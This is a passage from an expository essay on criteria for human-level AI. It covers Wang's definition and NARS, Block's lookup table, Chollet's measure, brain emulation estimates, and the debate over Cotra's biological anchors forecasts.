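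Even at that level, matching human performance differs from responding as humans do. Ying and colleagues call the first "human-level" and the second "human-like", which includes making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social life, and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a machine with a perfect score would disagree with people more often than not.

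Errors are useful evidence of the procedure a system follows, as with the shop assistants. But a machine can share principles with humans, in Wang's sense, without making similar errors, because he expects a machine with a different past to make different mistakes.

### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang contrasts conventional programs, which do something in a predetermined correct way, with minds, which do their best with whatever they have. He defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient when the system knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are sufficient when they allow the system to carry out that procedure. To meet Wang's condition of insufficiency, a system must be finite, work in real time and be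 open.

A nurse alone on a night ward meets all three requirements. She is finite, with one pair of hands and a limited memory. Every physical system is finite, but Wang adds that an intelligent one has to manage its resources. She works in real time, because bells ring while she is busy with someone else, and help that comes an hour late may be worthless. She is open, because a patient can ask her for anything, including things that nobody trained her to do or that contradict what she believes. Wang accepts that a system can only take in certain signals or languages, but within those he allows no restriction on what people may tell it or ask of it.

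A payroll program is finite too, but it waits for the monthly file, runs until it has finished, and rejects any other kind of file. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already argued that human rationality is "bounded" by limited knowledge and computing power. Wang considers this too weak, because a system with limited abilities could still accept only the tasks it knows it can do, which his own conditions forbid.

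Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and to divide limited resources among unlimited demands. A system adapts if it attempts this, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a nurse adapts by bringing a patient water at two o'clock because he has asked for it at that time every night this week, even if tonight he is asleep. The learning must also happen within the lifetime of a single system. Wang therefore excludes evolution, because it changes a species without regard to what any individual has experienced.

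Wang's account is meant to distinguish intelligence from computation. In textbook computation, a programmer defines a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm that carries out the mapping, and implements it. This method fails if nobody can define the mapping, nobody has an algorithm for it, or the algorithm takes too long. Wang observes that people constantly face problems like these, such as deciding which of five patients to see first, and handle them reasonably well. He therefore treats a fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in computers. On this view, a pocket calculator has no intelligence, even though it never makes a mistake. Wang accepts that instinct is often simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment.

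Any AI that runs on a computer still consists of algorithms, but Wang argues that these need not operate at the level of whole problems. In his own system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), fixed rules govern each small step of inference, but the system chooses how to combine the steps as it runs, according to its current beliefs and priorities. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may combine the steps differently and reach a different answer because its experience has changed in between. Rapaport objects that AI researchers have always used heuristics, and that a heuristic is itself a precise algorithm for finding a good enough answer to a problem. He also asks who ever claimed that a single algorithm had to do everything.

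Rapaport is right that coping with a shortage of time does not set Wang's systems apart. A satellite navigation program that finds a good route in two seconds, instead of the best route in two hours, also works with limited resources, but it cannot learn to plan a funeral when its owner asks. Openness to new tasks therefore does more than finiteness to separate intelligence as Wang defines it from ordinary computing.

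Wang's definition also explains why he distrusts exams for machines. People are born with fairly similar problem-solving abilities, so a person who solves more problems on an IQ test has probably learned better. This inference fails for a machine built or trained for the test, because the machine may be unable to learn anything else. NARS, by contrast, has few skills when first switched on, but Wang designed it to acquire them, and what it can eventually do depends mostly on its experience.

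### Why Wang sees no room for a different kind of superintelligence

Forecasters often give one date for human-level AI and a later one for superintelligence, as if both were points on a single scale. Wang thinks the scale depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, it is possible and perhaps inevitable that machines will overtake people, because the machines' set keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles, engineers will understand those principles by the time they can build it. Later machines may be more powerful, but they follow the same principles and so, Wang argues, remain comprehensible. Animals and early AI systems can have less intelligence than people by implementing the principles only in part, but he sees no corresponding level above human intelligence. He calls anything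 that ran on fundamentally different principles beyond our comprehension an "artificial god" and sees no use in discussing it.

The argument is sound as a point about kinds of intelligence. On Wang's criterion, "superintelligence by 2035" has no clear meaning until the forecaster specifies in what respect the system would surpass humans. The claim that such machines would stay comprehensible is much weaker. A person can know the rules of chess and still not follow a grandmaster's plan, and engineers could likewise understand how a machine learns without understanding what it has learned. Wang also treats intelligence as a matter of degree, with one system more intelligent than another if it adapts more efficiently. He would not count a machine that adapted a thousand times as efficiently as any human as a new kind of intelligence, but most people who worry about superintelligence would worry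 about that machine.

### A lookup table that fits Wang's formula

Wang's formula for shared principles is F_C ≈ F_H, where F is the function from an agent's whole experience to its whole behaviour. A hypothetical table could list every stream of percepts that an agent could receive over its life, each with the actions that a human mind would have taken in response. Two copies of the table with different histories would use different languages, like the twins in Lisbon and Seoul. The table computes F_H perfectly, so it satisfies Wang's formula on a literal reading, although nothing in it learns.

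The table seems to meet two of Wang's three requirements. It works in real time because it finds the right row quickly, and it is open because it has a row for every task that anyone could set it. The third requirement, finiteness, excludes it in practice. An agent with a single yes-or-no sensor that it reads once a second could have any of 2^300 different histories after five minutes. That is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical table could have a row for each history.

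The table's knowledge may not be sufficient by Wang's standard, even though every answer is stored before the question arrives. Wang counts knowledge as sufficient only if it solves the problem perfectly. This table copies a human mind, including its mistakes, so the answer in the right row may not cure the patient.

A table of any size fails Wang's definition more clearly because he describes adaptation as a mechanism, and the table makes no predictions and has no resources to allocate. The formula does not include this requirement about what happens inside the system. Block had discussed a similar move, suggesting that some AI researchers might amend the behavioural definition so that sensible replies count only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. He answered that they would then have accepted his position, because they would be placing a condition on internal processing.

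That is true of a condition on how a system searches, but a forecaster could use a cruder one, such as a limit on size and response time, which anyone can check from outside. A criterion could require that a machine respond as a human would to any possible course of experience, answer within a minute, and fit inside one data centre. This would exclude the table without anyone examining how the machine works. The criterion would still be behavioural, because two machines that met it by completely different methods would both qualify. But it would be much more demanding than an exam, which covers only part of one possible course of experience.

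Block did not think limits on resources would settle the matter. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, or the changes in every neuron. Each further minute of conversation takes only more of the same calculation, so the resources required need not grow exponentially. Block still held that such a machine is arguably not intelligent, because it is calculating trajectories to mimic someone who is thinking. This example is far less persuasive than the lookup table. The simulated neurons interact as real ones do, so a forecaster who accepts the structure criterion has to count a good enough simulation of them as human-level AI.

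Wang's text fits best with a fairly broad criterion about processes. He specifies a problem at Marr's computational level, meeting unlimited demands with limited means. He adds some requirements at the algorithmic level, such as revising beliefs and dividing effort between tasks. He does not require strong equivalence with humans, since he allows that NARS may not be the only way to implement his definition. On this reading, the formula is shorthand that leaves out the mechanism. For machines that could be built, the literal reading and the broader one may rarely differ on whether a system learns, because a compact machine could hardly respond to every course of experience as a human would without learning. They could still differ on a machine that learned by a quite different principle but arrived at the same behaviour.

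### Chollet's measure of efficiency

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, proposed a measure that takes more than performance into account but does not require an account of the mechanism. In *On the measure of intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The measure covers a range of tasks and allows for how much the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise from that experience. Chollet objects to judging by skill alone because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. In rough outline, for a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task,

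intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a card game and the generalisation is equally hard for both. Each starts with 1,000 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 99,000 units of experience and the second needs 4,000. The measure divides by the sum of knowledge and experience, which is 100,000 for the first program and 5,000 for the second. The second is therefore twenty times as intelligent with respect to this game, although a spectator could not tell them apart by their play.

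Block's machine scores practically zero on Chollet's measure, because the programmers put every conversation into it in advance. Its prior knowledge is therefore astronomically large, and it never has to generalise. To calculate the score, an assessor needs to know what the programmers supplied but not how the machine searches its table. Two systems that learned by entirely different procedures would get the same score if they were equally efficient. The measure therefore falls between behavioural criteria, which depend only on what a system does, and Wang's criterion, which also depends on how it works. Unlike Wang's, Chollet's measure gives no credit to a system that tries to adapt but never becomes good at anything.

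Accounting for prior knowledge and experience is difficult. A newborn child has had almost no experience, but evolution has equipped it with a brain that readily learns about objects and faces, and nobody knows how much prior knowledge that amounts to. Chollet tries to address this problem with a set of tasks called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He based it on an explicit list of assumptions meant to be close to what humans know innately, so that people and machines can start from similar knowledge. ARC controls for prior knowledge better than it controls for experience. If a developer trains a system on a million similar puzzles, a high score again shows skill gained through training, unless the comparison accounts for that training.

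### The 2020 commentaries

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a 100-page collection of commentaries on Wang's article, with his reply, as the *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The contributors included Chollet, Shane Legg of DeepMind and John Laird, who works on cognitive architectures. According to OpenNARS's *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, Wang's definition received more agreement than any other in a related survey with 567 participants, though some respondents disputed the resource constraint. OpenNARS develops a version of Wang's system, so it is not a neutral source, and the most popular definition may still lack majority support.

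Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept that coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is a key sign of intelligence, but think that Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system, which they call "Resilient Experts" and "Fragile Geniuses". A bee illustrates the first kind in navigation. It finds its way by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and a running record of its own speed and direction. With so many back-up methods, it rarely lacks the knowledge it needs to navigate. Crosby and Shevlin can imagine a system that is equally well equipped in every domain and still intelligent. An example of a Fragile Genius is a composer who writes magnificent symphonies but cannot reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin conclude that the difficulty of the tasks a system can do should count for more.

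Wang's article provides the basis for an answer. He defines intelligence as a capacity, so an expert who no longer needs to adapt can keep the ability to do so. He also applies the condition of insufficiency when a task begins, before any solution exists. The composer has no procedure that guarantees a great symphony, so composing one means working with insufficient knowledge. This answer works better for the composer than for the bee. If evolution supplied most of the bee's methods, Wang has to call them instinct, however sophisticated they are, and many biologists would find that an odd distinction.

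If forecasters gave more weight to success, as Crosby and Shevlin propose, a machine that proved deep theorems but failed whenever the notation changed would get some credit. Forecasters would also have to specify how much credit the theorems deserve, so they would face the same problem of choosing weights as under the capability criterion.

Legg's disagreement with Wang is older and more basic. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

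Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π,

where π is the agent's policy, the rule for what it does after any history, and V_μ^π is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula has no term for time or memory. Any two machines with the same policy get the same score, even if one of them is a lookup table. Legg and Hutter did this on purpose. They called the addition of resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", because we do not normally judge how intelligent something is by the resources it uses.

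Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit. He adds that people do not usually consider it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is essentially what Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, does with infinite computing power. He considers their definition to be of something other than intelligence, but does not call it wrong. His first point gives only limited support for judging by method, because a timed test still judges results. His second point is about method and relies on the same intuition as Block's machine.

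Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one among many but objects to making it the single definition of AI, because he wants the field to be a "big tent" in which researchers with different aims can work side by side. He prefers a description from a 2016 report he co-wrote, which presents AI as a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act, but typically work quite differently. Wang's view is closer to Stone's than Stone suggests. Wang writes that no working definition is the correct one and that researchers may choose their own if they state it clearly.

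A field can pursue several aims, but a forecaster who gives a single date has to pick one. Stone's other complaint is more serious for forecasting. He points out that "adapt to its environment" and "insufficient knowledge and resources" become clear only after two and a half pages of explanation, so the definition is less exact than Wang himself says a good one should be. Anyone judging whether a forecast made in Wang's terms had come true would need to work out a test from those pages, including how well a machine must manage its memory and how unfamiliar a task it must attempt.

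## Forecasts that take the brain as the standard

A forecaster who finds Wang's principles too vague can use the human brain as the standard instead, since it is a physical object that people can measure. Forecasters have done this in two ways. Some predict when researchers will copy a human brain. Others take only a number from the brain, usually an estimate of how much computation it does, and use it to predict when people will build a human-level machine, which may not resemble a brain in any other way.

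### Copying a brain

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain in detail, translate the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for this in *Whole Brain Emulation*. The most likely scanning method would be to preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices, and image each slice under a microscope, which would destroy the original brain. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimate how each part responds. A computer would run the resulting model by updating the state of every part from moment to moment.

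Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires little understanding of how the whole brain produces intelligence. Similarly, a clerk can copy a contract in a language he can't read, as long as he copies every letter. Researchers still need to know how the brain's parts work and which details matter, just as the clerk needs to know to copy the accents but not the stains.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from mere simulation. They describe a brain by its state x at time t, its inputs I and its outputs O:

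x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer simulates the brain if it gives roughly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain if its rule for getting from one state to the next is also the same as the brain's, once its states have been translated into the brain's. This is a more exact version of the structure criterion. The brain is probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow. In practice, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow the emulation to diverge from the original, as long as the original could have behaved that way with slightly different noise.

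*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between matching behaviour and matching information processing with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A judge who knew the writer only from the diary could not tell which answer was genuine.

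Anyone who forecasts an emulation still has to define success. Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels. At one level, the copy shows brain activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep, and at the next it shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. At a higher level, it resembles one person's brain more than anyone else's and keeps most of that person's memories. They also describe a copy that can do all the tasks of some human job, a capability criterion, but they largely set this level aside because it is hard to operationalise.

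### When the hardware would be ready

The date also depends on how much biological detail the copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a copy of a human brain at different levels of detail, then calculated when $1 million would buy that much power. They used a fast trend from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, fast trend | Earliest year, slow trend |
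|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, connections and firing | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also electrical currents within each cell | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly expected one of the first three rows to be detailed enough. For the second row, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 small compartments of cells, each needing 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10^22 operations a second. They concluded that if this level of detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. Even the slow trend is consistent with that if somebody spends $1 billion, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049.

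These dates are only for hardware, and emulation also requires a brain scan. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, therefore ran many randomised scenarios that also covered funding, scanning technology and progress in neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

### Where scanning, modelling and simulation stand

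Scanning has advanced furthest in small animals. By 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams for the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough to show synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 10^11 neurons in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to check.

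Modelling is a more basic problem, because a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of them in 1986. Nearly 40 years later, models reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, such as basic movement, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as unsolved. Recording live activity would help, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts recorded about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to capture individual signals.

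Progress in simulation, which looks closest to completion, is misleading. Researchers have run networks of nearly human size on large clusters of graphics processors, but with simplified neurons and without a scanned human brain to copy. These runs show that the computers can handle networks of that size, but they are weak evidence about when anyone will emulate a person.

### Giving the copy a body

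Wang objects that a copied brain without a human body and history may not behave like a human. The objection about history is weaker for a copy of a particular adult, because the scan should capture her memories and skills. It applies fully to a generic human brain that researchers assemble from typical data, and to whatever the adult's copy experiences after it starts running.

Sandberg and Bostrom in effect accept Wang's premise and try to supply the missing experience by simulating a body and its surroundings as well as the brain. The body simulator turns the brain's signals into movements, and the environment simulator calculates the effects of those movements, which return to the brain as sights, sounds and touch. They consider this necessary for long-term function because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days.

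Simulating a body and its surroundings would not take much computing power. The estimates are around a hundred trillion operations a second for the muscles of a whole body, and several hundred trillion for surroundings realistic enough to fool the senses. The total is less than a ten-millionth of the 10^22 operations a second for the brain in the second row of the table.

The difficulty is deciding how much of the body to include with the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires only the brain and some parts of the body, but they note that the spinal cord learns too. If researchers attached a scanned brain to a standard spinal cord, the emulated person might be practically paralysed for months while the two adapted to each other. Most people would still consider her the same person, as they do a patient with a spinal injury, but a forecaster who required her to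 behave normally would have to wait. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connecting brain models to bodies and interactive environments was not yet standard practice in 2025, so nobody has tested that assumption on anything like a human brain.

### Using the brain as a measure of computation

Most forecasters who mention the brain use it to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, and do not expect anyone to copy it. They reason that if a brain achieves human intelligence with a certain amount of computation, a machine might need a similar amount. They usually define human-level AI by its behaviour.

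Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance at its tasks. He thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be necessary. His central figure is a ten-millionth of the 10^22 in Sandberg and Bostrom's second row. The figures can differ so much because an emulation has to reproduce the electrical currents in each cell, while a machine that only matches the brain's performance can leave out any current that doesn't affect the result.

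Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, used estimates of this kind in a 2020 report on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, budgets would grow and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The forecast date is when the largest training run that somebody will pay for reaches that amount.

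Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra averaged several guesses, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that led to humans, which is vastly more. The genome anchor is the computation needed to train a network whose size is based on the human genome. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors for training an artificial neural network of roughly the brain's size, with different versions for tasks that last seconds or years. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

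### The lifetime anchor and today's models

The lifetime anchor is simple to calculate. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, does

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 operations to train, a tenth of the lifetime anchor. Larger models soon passed the anchor. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. That is 38 lifetimes' worth by Carlsmith's central figure, but the multiple depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom collected many older estimates, and the table multiplies some of them by the same 10^9 seconds.

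| Basis of the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Operations in 10^9 seconds | Lifetimes in Llama 3.1's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up from the retina | 10^14 | 10^23 | 380 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 10^24 | 38 |
| Energy used by nerve fibres | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^24 | 19 |
| 10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^25 | About 2 |
| Treating single proteins as processors | 10^23 | 10^32 | Less than a millionth |

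If any of the first four estimates is right, a lifetime's worth of computation does not by itself guarantee human-level AI, unless Llama 3.1 was already human-level. Whether the lifetime anchor was right therefore depends on the criterion for human-level AI. Chen and colleagues, who think that frontier language models have reached human-level intelligence, could say that the anchor was about right. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, would have to say that it was too low or that developers used the computation poorly. On Wang's criterion, the total is almost no guide to whether a machine is human-level, because a machine can do any number of operations without adapting as a mind does.

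The comparison also does not show that a model has learned 38 times as much as a person. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation evolution used to shape it. Including that computation would move the estimate towards the evolution anchor, which no training run has come near.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the computation needed for AGI depends on how much its builders know about intelligence. A forecast therefore needs, he says, the computing power available each year, the rate at which knowledge improves, and the amount of computing power required at each level of knowledge. People can extrapolate the first from graphs, but he thinks they know almost nothing about the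 last, so they can't predict when AGI will be built from computing power alone.

Yudkowsky wrote much of the essay as an imaginary argument with Moravec, who had estimated in 1988 that the brain does 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky accepts that the hardware forecast was good, but he treats the fact that strong AI had not arrived by then as a failure of the method. Several readers complained in the comments that this was unfair to Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Moravec had expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough before 2010, but $1,000 personal computers only by 2030. Christiano read Moravec's forecast for AI as somewhere between those dates.

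Yudkowsky also argues that skilled builders could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must do much of its work in parallel. A fast chip can do 1,000 parallel steps one after another, but a parallel machine cannot always split up 1,000 steps that depend on each other. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation. A commenter, jacob_cannell, replied that the brain is already about as efficient as practical computers of the usual kind can ever be. Both could be right about energy, since the practical limit can be above the theoretical minimum, but neither claim establishes how many operations intelligence needs.

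### The defenders' reply

Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort put into AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that forecasters should also consider labour and time, but give computation the most attention because it had changed the most. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, was not convinced and asked whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware.

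Christiano described a chess experiment that supports both views. With modern software, a player could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did. With modern hardware, the saving would have been far more than 1,000-fold. Hardware mattered much more on that measure. But the old software could not use enough extra computation to reach the 2015 standard, so reaching it required better software. A brain-based estimate is therefore safest when existing methods keep improving with more computation, and it can fail badly when they stop improving.

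Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report on different grounds. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objected that Yudkowsky made the report sound as though it assumed modern machine learning would produce transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard people name, but still found the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines. If a known method would work with a certain amount of computation, AI should arrive by the time people can afford that amount, and a better method would only make it arrive sooner.

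This argument is a good answer to the complaint that researchers may find something more efficient than a brain. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone knows the required computation, because it assumes that training a network of the brain's size with the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI, and nobody has shown that.

### The record so far

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited Cotra's report and found that its largest error, which had little to do with brains, was underestimating the growth of effective computation (the amount of computing combined with the efficiency of algorithms). Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated model in 2023, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but figures compiled by the research group Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which became about three times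 as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30%.

Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to reach the same accuracy. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Alexander says that efficiency has in fact improved faster at the frontier, where researchers still had many easy gains to find. Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

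The growth rate matters so much because effective computation has to grow so far, about a trillionfold by Alexander's estimate. That would take nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold a year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Starting from 2020, the dates would be about 2042 and 2032. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch's figures, the forecast date for AGI was 2030.

Alexander thinks this vindicates much of the method, and points out that 2030 fits current opinion. But agreement with other people's forecasts is much weaker evidence than the arrival of AGI would be. The new data also test only how fast computation grew, not how much human-level AI requires. The method was supposed to estimate that requirement from the brain, and Alexander's main evidence for the estimate is that it fits his sense of how far AI has come and how far it has to go. He adds that keeping only the anchor he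 finds most plausible, a brain-sized network working on tasks that take hours to days, would hardly change the result, and he can't tell whether that reflects good design or luck.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He expected a new approach to make calculations like Cotra's obsolete, which Alexander thinks had not happened by 2026. But Yudkowsky also expected AI well before 2050, which most forecasters now consider likely. If AI arrives in 2030, Karnofsky can say that Cotra's median of 2052 held as an upper bound, but the bound will have been off by 22 years, too much to help anyone prepare.

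## Whether body and experience separate the two criteria

Wang expects any machine that works on human principles to behave differently from a person if its body and history differ, much like the emulated person with an unfamiliar spinal cord. How much this matters to a forecast depends on which behaviour the forecaster cares about and how much a machine can learn about human life without living as a human.

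### One rule, two histories

Wang's reasoning system, NARS, can show how one way of processing information leads to opposite behaviour. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, defines two measures of how well a system's experience supports a statement such as "dogs are friendly". If the system has met w relevant cases, of which w⁺ were positive, then

frequency = w⁺ / w, confidence = w / (w + 1).

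Frequency is the share of cases that were positive. Confidence rises towards 1 as cases accumulate, because one more case then has less effect on the frequency. Wang sets the constant in the formula to 1 by default, but a designer could choose a larger number to make the system allow for more future cases.

Suppose someone installs one copy of NARS in a pet shop and another in a kennel for guard dogs. The first meets ten dogs, nine of them friendly, and the second meets four, one friendly.

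| | Pet shop | Kennels | Both records combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly dogs / all dogs | 9 / 10 | 1 / 4 | 10 / 14 |
| Frequency | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Confidence | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
| Possible frequency after one more dog | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

If a child asks whether strange dogs are usually friendly, the first copy answers yes and the second answers no. Both apply the same rule, so they match on the information-processing criterion but differ in behaviour. The last row follows an idea in the lecture notes *NARS as an AGI*, which use the same measures to give a range for the frequency in the near future. The row shows that the next dog cannot change either copy's answer.

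Early experience has the most influence, because NARS generalises from a single case. A copy given only the premises that ravens are birds and that ravens are black concludes that birds are black, with frequency 1 and confidence 1/2. A copy whose first example was a swan would reach the opposite conclusion with the same confidence.

Later experience can remove such disagreements. If both copies move to a park and meet the same 100 dogs, 70 of them friendly, the first will have met 79 friendly dogs out of 110 and the second 71 out of 104. These frequencies are 0.72 and 0.68, so the gap between the copies has shrunk from 0.65 to less than 0.04. Systems with the same principles therefore tend to agree once they share enough evidence, but they go on disagreeing about things that one of them cannot perceive. For example, a copy without a microphone will never hear which growls are playful, however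 many dogs it meets.

The body also affects the processing, though less obviously. NARS rarely has time to use all its stored knowledge, so it answers from what seems most relevant. On a slow computer, the pet-shop copy might retrieve only two of its ten dogs before it has to reply. If one of the two was the unfriendly dog, it would give a frequency of 0.5. A faster copy with the same software and history would still give 0.9. Anyone who applies the information-processing criterion has to disregard such differences in speed and memory, because otherwise no two people would count as sharing the same principles either.

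### One record, many rules

Systems can also behave alike while following different rules. Suppose a third machine estimates the chance that a dog is friendly as (w⁺ + 1) / (w + 2), a formula that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives 0.83 for the pet shop's dogs and 0.33 for the kennels', where NARS gives 0.90 and 0.25. If both machines answer yes whenever their estimate is above one half, they will always give the same answer after the same history, because Laplace's formula gives a number above one half exactly when NARS does. A judge can therefore never tell them apart by their yes-or-no answers, but could do so by asking for their estimates after a single friendly dog, when NARS gives 1.00 and the third machine gives 0.67.

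In that case a better question settles the matter, but a finite record always leaves some possibilities open. If the judge has heard answers to 12 of 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to answer the remaining eight.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks describes two toy cars he built, Tom and Jerry. Each had four one-bit infrared sensors and a control program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One part of the program steered towards anything that moved, another stopped the car when something was too close, and neither part had any information about the other. The cars therefore followed moving objects but stayed a little way back, and an observer might wrongly suppose that each car was trying to keep a certain distance.

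Turing's game tests only conversation, but the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a "total Turing test" that also covers what people do with their senses and limbs. In Harnad's *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), a candidate must do everything that real people can do, and a person must be unable to distinguish how it does these things from how real people do them. It need not look human, and Harnad thought that film robots had already made audiences less prejudiced about appearance. He wanted to give a machine's builders less freedom, and argued that a test of only some human abilities leaves open far more possible explanations than scientists normally face when they fit a theory to data.

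Harnad's test is a demanding version of the imitation criterion. It makes a match in processing more likely, because fewer mechanisms can produce the whole range of human behaviour than can produce part of it. But the result also depends much more on the body, since a machine that processes information as humans do but moves on wheels would fail when it had to climb stairs.

### Whether a laptop has a body

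Brooks thought that a machine needs a body to become intelligent. His "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He wrote that typed input and output "are no longer of interest" because they are not physically grounded. He preferred robots that kept checking their surroundings to programs that reasoned about a stored description of them, since the world is "its own best model" and always up to date.

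Brooks based the order in which to build AI abilities mainly on evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings. He considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start there, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his own.

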